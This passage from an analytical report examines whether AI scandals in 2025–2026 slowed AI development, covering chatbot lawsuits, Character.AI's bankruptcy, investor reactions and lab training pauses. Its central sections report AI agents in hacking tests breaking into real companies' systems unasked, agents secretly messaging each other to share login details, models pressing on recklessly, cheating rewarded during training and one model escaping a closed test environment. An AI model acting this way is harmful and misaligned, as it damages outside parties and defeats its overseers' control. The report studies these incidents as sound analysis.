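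There is little sign that that promise delayed later models. On 4 April, three weeks before the update, Altman had already postponed GPT-5 by "a few months" because OpenAI thought it could make the model much better and needed more computing capacity. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, about when he had said it would. The scandal probably influenced what OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do. The company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests.

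OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users were upset, some because they had come to treat the old model as a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers. The Raine family sued less than three weeks later. Subscribers could still use GPT-4o until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT despite further protests, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

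Lawyers for the families blamed GPT-4o's agreeableness for deaths, while people who liked that same trait got OpenAI to keep selling the model for six more months. Neither group's pressure delayed a newer model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, six days after the seven suits, and GPT-5.2 a month later. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the eight states' suits, the states allege that OpenAI has hurried from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

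### Meta's leaked rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules, which allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the rules were genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded information about chatbots' effects on children from seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI.

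Meta's shares hardly moved on the day of the report or the day after. In October Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2025 capital expenditure from $66 billion to $70 billion. The company earns nearly all its money from advertising, so even a complete ban on chatbot companions for teenagers would have cost it little.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Change | Effect on more capable models |
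|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives under-18s a separate, more restricted model | None known |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | New tests before launches; no known delay |
| August 2025 | Meta starts training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers | Some retraining of existing chatbots |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | None known |
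| October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress | Extra training of a model already on sale |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s and checks users' ages | None known |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from their behaviour | None known |
| January 2026 | Meta announces a suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters | None known |
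| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | None; newer models had replaced it |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves its plan for erotic chat | None known |

Nearly all of these are product restrictions. The October update to GPT-5 took the most research work, because more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI write and judge better answers. The company said unsatisfactory replies in these conversations fell by 65% to 80%. The update took time that specialists in model behaviour might have used for other work, but this kind of training uses far less compute than building a new model.

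OpenAI's erotic chat is the clearest case of a dropped feature. Altman had announced it for December 2025, for adults whose age OpenAI had verified. OpenAI postponed it twice, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had been shelved indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora, as part of a drive to concentrate on its main products. Dropping the erotic chat may therefore have freed a little staff time and compute for better models.

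### OpenAI's funding before and after the suits

| Date | Event | Valuation | New money for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | $157 billion | $6.6 billion |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $300 billion | up to $40 billion |
| August 2025 | Raine family sues | | |
| October 2025 | Staff sell shares to investors | $500 billion | none |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits | | |
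| March 2026 | Funding round | $852 billion | $122 billion |

In early August 2025, before the Raine suit, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a share sale at a $500 billion valuation. The October sale went ahead at that valuation about five weeks after the suit, so investors evidently didn't demand a discount for the risk of similar claims. The $6.6 billion they paid went to current and former employees, so the sale reflects investors' confidence in OpenAI but didn't fund any training.

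OpenAI's March 2026 round brought in $122 billion, including money for training, at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation includes the new money, so investors priced the existing company at $730 billion, 46% more than in October. By March the San Francisco court had coordinated the first twelve cases, and the investors must have known about them. They could not have known about the nine state suits, which began in June and could prove more expensive. OpenAI might have raised even more without the litigation, but it had just raised $122 billion, so the lawsuits had not left it short of money for compute.

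### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI is the strongest case since 2022 of a scandal helping to bring down an AI company. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

But the company's accounts suggest that it would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that 404 Media reported from Adams's statement to the court.

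| Character.AI | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Compute, 2025 | $10 million |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue in its best month ever | $5.3 million |

Character.AI spent about $9.5 million a month on compute and staff in 2026, after deep cuts. Even with record revenue and no legal bills, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. Its actual loss in August was $8–9 million. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

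The scandal also hurt the company beyond its legal costs. It lost users to the ban on open-ended chat for minors, though perhaps not very many. State attorneys general say that minors hold 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). These may have been among its keenest users. The bigger loss may have been new investment, because a company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and few investors want to take on lawsuits over children's deaths. No investor has publicly said that the lawsuits put them off, so this is a guess.

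Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026, Smirks and Pangs, a company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app, brand and models at auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The sale excludes minors' accounts. The attorneys general of 42 states had moved to block an earlier version of the sale. The court is due to consider the final bids on 7 and 8 December.

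The bankruptcy had little effect on frontier research because Character.AI had already stopped competing in it. In August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the startup's technology and took back both founders. Character.AI said at the time that it would rely more on other companies' models, and it later saved money by adapting models that anyone can download. Shazeer, the person best placed to build a frontier model for Character.AI, was co-leading Google's work on Gemini before the scandal started.

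### Do small companies suffer more?

The same legal bill is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. A $10 million bill would have exceeded Character.AI's loss for a month, but it would be less than one ten-thousandth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026. Google and Meta could pay it out of a few hours' revenue.

Like Character.AI, OpenAI earns most of its money from a single chatbot and loses money, and it faces many more suits over deaths and delusions than Character.AI did. It has survived because investors keep funding it, so having only one product doesn't fully explain Character.AI's troubles. According to Bot Mutiny, Koebler similarly argues that chatbots are expensive for every company to run, but that OpenAI and Anthropic can raise new cash, and Google and Meta can subsidise theirs with advertising. Investors in OpenAI were buying a share in some of the world's best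 models, while Character.AI by 2026 had an entertainment app that ran on models made by others.

A death linked to a chatbot does not always ruin a small developer. In 2023 a Belgian widow blamed a chatbot on the app Chai for her husband's suicide. Chai was smaller than Character.AI and was still in business two years later, but it did not face a comparable series of American lawsuits. Because the two startups' legal troubles were so different, studies of many incidents are a better test of whether size matters than this comparison.

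## AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers while working as agents. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

### The disclosures

Developers test how well their models can hack so they know which safeguards each one needs before release. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Developers usually switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and they are supposed to keep the test computers off the internet.

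On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI never meant to release. The models had been taking a hacking test and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in late August 2026, traces the incident back to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages. In July they used the messages to share login details and divide up the work. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". The agents that broke in obtained a limited amount of private data. They kept going for days to satisfy a scoring rule that wasn't in OpenAI's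 version of the test, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July, found three break-ins the next day and announced them on 30 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding, these were connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they weren't. In one case, Claude got into the database of a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. A wider search later found a fourth case, from January.

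Meta confirmed a similar case in early August. It also blamed an error by Irregular, which had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

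On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three websites in May during a test run by Irregular, apparently treating them as part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Also in September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

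| Break-in | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–12 July | 21 July | about 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | from April | 30 July | up to four months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September | about eight months |
| Google | May | 18 September | about four months |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | September, to the Australian government | about three months |

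By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had reportedly bypassed safeguards or acted without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026). Most were probably minor. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found nothing as serious as the four cases it had already found.

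Some of the delay was due to ignorance. Anthropic didn't know about its first three cases until it looked for them, and the two victims it reached hadn't noticed either. OpenAI had more warning, because in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant the agents' behaviour was.

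The delays also limited the effect of public anger. By the time Anthropic disclosed the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the company already had several newer models, so criticism could no longer slow the development of Opus 4.6.

### Why these cases are a harder test

If scandals slow AI progress, these should have slowed it more than the earlier ones, because no user had asked the agents to enter the systems of Hugging Face or the other victims. In most of the earlier scandals, the company could partly blame users. Kevin Roose had urged Bing's chatbot to reveal its dark side, and X's users had asked Grok to undress strangers.

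The companies still had a partial excuse, because they had told the models to hack something and had switched off some safeguards first. Anthropic relied on this in July, when it called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's behaviour. Claude had been told that it was offline, so it arguably had reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation.

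In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement after studying the first three cases in more depth. It concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, but they always said first that they thought it was simulated.

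OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. During one run, its models had increasingly cheated on difficult tasks, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

The break-ins are harder to fix than the earlier scandals. Product restrictions like the cap on Bing chats would not have been enough, because the released products already had most of the necessary protection. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The danger was in the laboratory, where developers train and test unreleased models, so they had to make the repairs there.

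In its first announcement, OpenAI said that it was imposing strict controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity". No developer had said anything similar publicly about Sydney, Gemini's images or Grok's posts. The statement is credible because OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic and Google and had no obvious reason to advertise a slowdown, except perhaps to look responsible. The pauses in training that followed are the most likely examples so far of a scandal slowing AI progress.

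The break-ins also involved agents from several companies. After Bard's mistake about the telescope, investors could move their money to Microsoft. But by September 2026, a customer who left OpenAI over its break-in would have struggled to find a leading American developer whose agents had not also broken into an outside system. This pattern could make investors and legislators doubt the whole industry.

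However, the cases were less independent than they look. Irregular was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Willison (2026) quotes a report that also links it to an OpenAI incident, though OpenAI describes the Hugging Face test as internal. Irregular's faulty set-ups therefore account for many of the break-ins. But models from three developers attacked real targets when those set-ups made it possible, which suggests that the behaviour is common.

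Researchers who had long warned about AI saw the Hugging Face break-in as confirmation. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the development of smarter models, called it a "warning shot", and Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Connor Leahy had used the phrase "warning shot" about Sydney in 2023, and no leading developer paused. In 2026, however, OpenAI itself adopted the phrase. *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that governments were also hardening their position by October, partly because human hackers had begun to use AI agents.

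The break-ins did little visible harm, so in that respect they were a milder test of how scandals affect AI investment and progress. No OpenAI customer lost data in the July incident, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation. Parents whose teenager has died have a much stronger claim on public sympathy than a company that has to repair its servers.

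### Did Alphabet's shares fall?

On Saturday 19 September, Holloway (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*, reported that investors had not reacted to Google's confirmation. The Straits Times had published its copy of the *Wall Street Journal*'s story at 7:30 on Friday evening, New York time, three and a half hours after trading closed. If the news broke at around that time, investors could not react in a normal trading session until Monday, two days after Holloway's article appeared.

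Alphabet did fall the following week. Its shares closed at $337.83 on Wednesday 23 September, down 3.8% on the week, according to Terzo (2026), in *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own*. The wider market rose. The S&P 500 went from 7,650.50 on Friday, the closing figure given by BÖRSE ONLINE, to 7,718.40 on Wednesday, a gain of 0.9%. If Alphabet would otherwise have moved exactly with the index, its abnormal return over the three days was:

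**CAR = −3.8% − 0.9% = −4.7%**

Alphabet was worth about $4.1 trillion after the fall, so the abnormal loss was roughly $200 billion. That is more than twice the estimate for the week of the Gemini images scandal, but only because the company had grown so much, and the two losses are almost the same in percentage terms. The recent loss is larger when measured against the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, which rose by about 3%, giving an abnormal return of nearly −7%.

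"On the week" may mean since the previous Wednesday, in which case some of the fall could have come before Google's confirmation. The gap could also be due to chance. If Alphabet's shares fluctuate as much on an ordinary day as assumed for 2024, a three-day gap of at least 4.7 points would occur about one time in fourteen.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation. By Wednesday, a strong economic report had raised fears of inflation and put pressure on shares, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026). That pressure affected the whole market, so the abnormal return already adjusts for most of it. News that affected only Alphabet would be harder to rule out.

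The claim that Alphabet's shares were "unmoved" is therefore unsupported. They probably did worse than the market in the first days after the news, though it is much less certain that the break-ins were the reason. Terzo thought the market had "mixed feelings", and the shares were still up 34% over the year.

An earlier fall, in June, had a clearer cause. Alphabet's shares dropped 5% in one day, and fell further the next, after it lost several leading AI researchers, including Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI founder it had rehired in 2024. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* says investors quickly connected the departures with doubts about Google's lead in AI. Bard's mistake and the Gemini images had also made investors worry that Google was falling behind. The break-ins raised a different worry, about control, and the market's response to them looks larger than its response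 to the researchers' departures only if the index is chosen to favor that conclusion.

The share prices of Meta and Microsoft are poorer tests of how investors reacted. Meta launched its first coding agent, Muse Code, on 5 August, at almost the same time as it confirmed its break-in (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*), so any movement in its share price that week would reflect both events. Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI, but even a serious loss of confidence in OpenAI might barely move Microsoft's share price because of its other businesses.

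### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic was the best test of what investors thought because OpenAI was still private, nearly all of Anthropic's business is AI, and Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by September. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November.

Anthropic's base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. It was the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, to about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

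The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping promises in February to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some signatories were safety researchers, and others wanted AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

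| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, close | about $97 |
| Within a week | below $83 |
| 4 December | about $120 |

The first-day rise is weak evidence that investors dismissed the statement. New shares often rise when trading starts, because banks tend to set the offer price low enough to be sure of selling them all. The large investors who bought at $83 had also spent weeks studying the company, and they had about a day after the statement to change their minds.

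The later dip is not good evidence that the statement worked, either. Anthropic's shares fell at least 14% from their first close to their low point, according to prices in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) and the Associated Press report. People were signing the statement during those days, but new shares are often volatile, and no investor is known to have sold because of it. An event study can't show whether the statement caused the fall, because Anthropic's shares had no earlier trading record to compare with. By 4 December, four days after Anthropic announced a delay to its next large training run, the shares were about 45% above the offer price.

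The share sale is much stronger evidence than these price movements. Investors paid $81 billion less than four months after Anthropic's first disclosure, and ten weeks after the company judged its own models' conduct reckless. The sum is more than six times the capital expenditure of Musk's AI unit in 2025. Anthropic might have raised more, or sold its shares at a higher price, without the break-ins, but the break-ins clearly did not stop it from raising money for compute.

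### Danger as a sign of capability

Some investors may have found the break-ins encouraging. A model that can break into a well-defended system without help is evidently powerful, and companies might pay for a version that finds weaknesses in their own defences. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay and colleagues that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, "which their investors read as a story of how powerful" they are. He pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to raise money.

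OpenAI's announcement partly supports this view. In it, OpenAI described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", argued that such models could help security teams find flaws before attackers did, and invited those teams to apply for access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also treated the incident as a sign that models were getting better at long, complicated attacks. Google presented its case as a safety success, because Gemini had recognised that it had gone too far and stopped. Terzo suggested that the disclosure supported Google's sales pitch for security products and might win the company more business than it lost through damage to its reputation.

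The way the companies disclosed the break-ins suggests that they did not see them as good publicity. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already reported the July attack, Meta confirmed its case as the press was reporting it, and Google confirmed its case four months after the event. If they had expected to profit from these stories, they would have told them sooner. Anthropic looked for its own cases and published them quickly, but it stressed that Claude had used basic techniques and had found no complex flaws. The Hugging Face attack was technically impressive because OpenAI's models discovered several previously unknown weaknesses, but Gemini guessed a password, which is not impressive.

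A company also needs to trust an agent, however capable it is, before giving it access to its systems. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that trust in frontier models had been "eroded" and that he expected their developers to lose business as a result. He said security had already become more important to companies choosing a supplier. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, asked how other organisations could contain these models if the developers couldn't.

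The available sales figures don't yet show who is right. Terzo noted that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year to $24.77 billion, and that nearly 90% of the 100 largest US companies were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. Those customers had signed up before they knew about Gemini's break-ins. Large companies often buy software on contracts of a year or more, so any loss of trust might not reduce the developers' revenue until 2027.

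## Delays and pauses in 2026, and what caused them

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed training runs and releases, and publicly cited safety as the reason. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. But these delays can be attributed to a scandal only if they would not have happened without one, and the companies gave several different reasons for them.

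| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped or postponed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training on its newest models; its largest planned run | The break-in, and a new model's hacking ability |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | A model had escaped a closed test environment |
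| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standard |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of safety, not an incident |

### OpenAI's pauses

The July stoppage has the clearest cause, because OpenAI itself attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that immediately after the break-in it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

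The August pause had at least two causes. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the models it was preparing for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run when it announced the pause on 18 August. By then it had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the break-in, might be able to find unknown security flaws and carry out whole attacks alone. OpenAI had committed in its rules to pausing development of a model that reached this "Critical" level, so it would probably have paused some of Astra's training in August even if its agents had not broken into Hugging Face. The OECD's incident monitor classed the Astra case as a hazard because nobody had been harmed (OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026)).

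OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported, although the incident had made them more urgent. The company had a reason to prefer this explanation, since building a very powerful model is less embarrassing than losing control of one. The slowdown's start date might have shown whether it was a reaction to the incident, but OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

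Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Some social media users suspected that laboratories might start citing safety to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such excuses from real safety concerns.

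The new monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the two weeks did. The company now uses other AI systems to monitor its models during training and testing, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for every run of the monitored models. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

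OpenAI stopped work again a month later. It halted training and testing of its top models on 20 September after one got out of a closed test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. In November the company confirmed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models at some point since July (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)). If SnipVote's summary is accurate, an incident directly caused this delay too.

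On 28 September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been too persistent, so the break-in probably made OpenAI stricter about this fault. But OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it also had an obvious reason to look careful.

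### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced three restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Each affects a different stage of a model's life cycle.

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) until its filters against misuse improve. Models already on sale are unaffected. In addition, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei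 called this restriction an experiment.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that advance frontier AI, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

Amodei wrote that the training delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The denial is fairly credible because Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days, and hiding a serious security failure from its new shareholders could have led to lawsuits.

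But the denial rules out an incident only as the immediate reason for this delay, not as a reason for Anthropic's wider change of policy. In September, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to them. The November essay presents the new restrictions as further steps in the same plan.

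A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Moving 100 people to other work is harder to fake than a change of date, but only Anthropic knows its original schedule.

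### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the training delay. In the model, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

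The estimate rests on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. The rest of the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. During the six weeks, researchers go on improving their training methods and their existing models.
2. The January run starts with those improvements, so it should produce a somewhat better model than the November run would have. That recovers part of the lost time.
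3. The most dangerous capabilities are likely to come from later models. The delay affects those mainly because AI now does much of the research, and for six weeks Anthropic's researchers have to use an older assistant.
4. The older assistant is only slightly worse, so the research slows only slightly.

Suppose that the new model would have made research 6% faster. That figure is invented, and the Project's model is much more detailed, but it shows how the arithmetic can work:

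**42 days × 6% ≈ 2.5 days**

Repeated delays slow progress more than a single delay. The Project expects that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for every new model while AI was speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They give the same reason the effect isn't larger: research continues with the best model already in use.

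| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 15% cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | An "intelligence explosion" | about a year |

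The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also published by the AI Futures Project. In its example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research, so the cap would reduce the research itself rather than postpone one stage of it. All these figures come from one organisation's model, which assumes that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. The organisation also campaigns for a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to stress how little Anthropic's restrictions achieve.

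Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. If a rival is close behind, the delay affects the frontier even less. However, transferring 100 researchers could make the delay longer than modeled, because it would disrupt some of Anthropic's other research.

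### What started the September debate

Amodei's September essay made slowing down AI a mainstream subject, but calls to do so had begun earlier. On 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

After the break-in, leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI used the same language in August, saying it was "pacing" its work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the case for preparing to slow down had been just as sound before the break-in (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). But he observed that many people became far more alarmed as the details emerged, especially the news that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for months (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

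By September, the break-in had brought the existing proposal a larger audience. Amodei's essay added the support of a chief executive whose own company would have to slow down. He wrote that a pause had made little sense when campaigners raised it in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. Newer models could act on their own and misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thought an extra year or two would now be useful.

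### What investors thought of slowing down

Investors had a lot to lose from a real slowdown. According to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (14 September 2026), optimism about AI had been the main reason share prices rose over the previous year and had kept them high despite the war with Iran and soaring energy costs.

OpenAI's investors were pressing it to grow faster and catch up with Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion. 刘 reported that some were disappointed when OpenAI's revenue rose 18% that quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The news came out at almost the same time as OpenAI's August pause, which suggests that the company was not slowing down to please its investors.

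Stock prices showed little sign that investors expected a serious slowdown. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 both rose between 18 and 23 September, after investors had had several days to absorb Amodei's essay. Many other things move an index, so this is weak evidence about the essay, but it makes a widespread fear that AI companies were about to stop growing seem unlikely.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, more than twice what Alphabet lost after Bard's mistake about the telescope. Investors may have thought a six-week delay was worthwhile if it avoided a disaster or a harsher law. They may also have taken the restrictions as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Or the rise may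 have had little to do with the delay, since the shares were volatile after less than two weeks of trading and Anthropic published other news that day. Whatever the reason, the delay did not set off a sell-off that would discourage other companies from copying it.

### What governments required

President Trump signed an executive order on vetting AI models in June 2026. Hugging Face did not report the attack until July, so the break-ins can't have prompted the order. Executive orders direct federal agencies and do not by themselves create new penalties for private companies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House in August that it was holding back Astra, and that an official called the notice voluntary. This suggests that no federal rule yet required such notice.

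The White House accord of 29 September did follow the break-ins. It is a set of voluntary commitments on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

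State laws are binding, but they mostly require documents.

| Measure | Binding? | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
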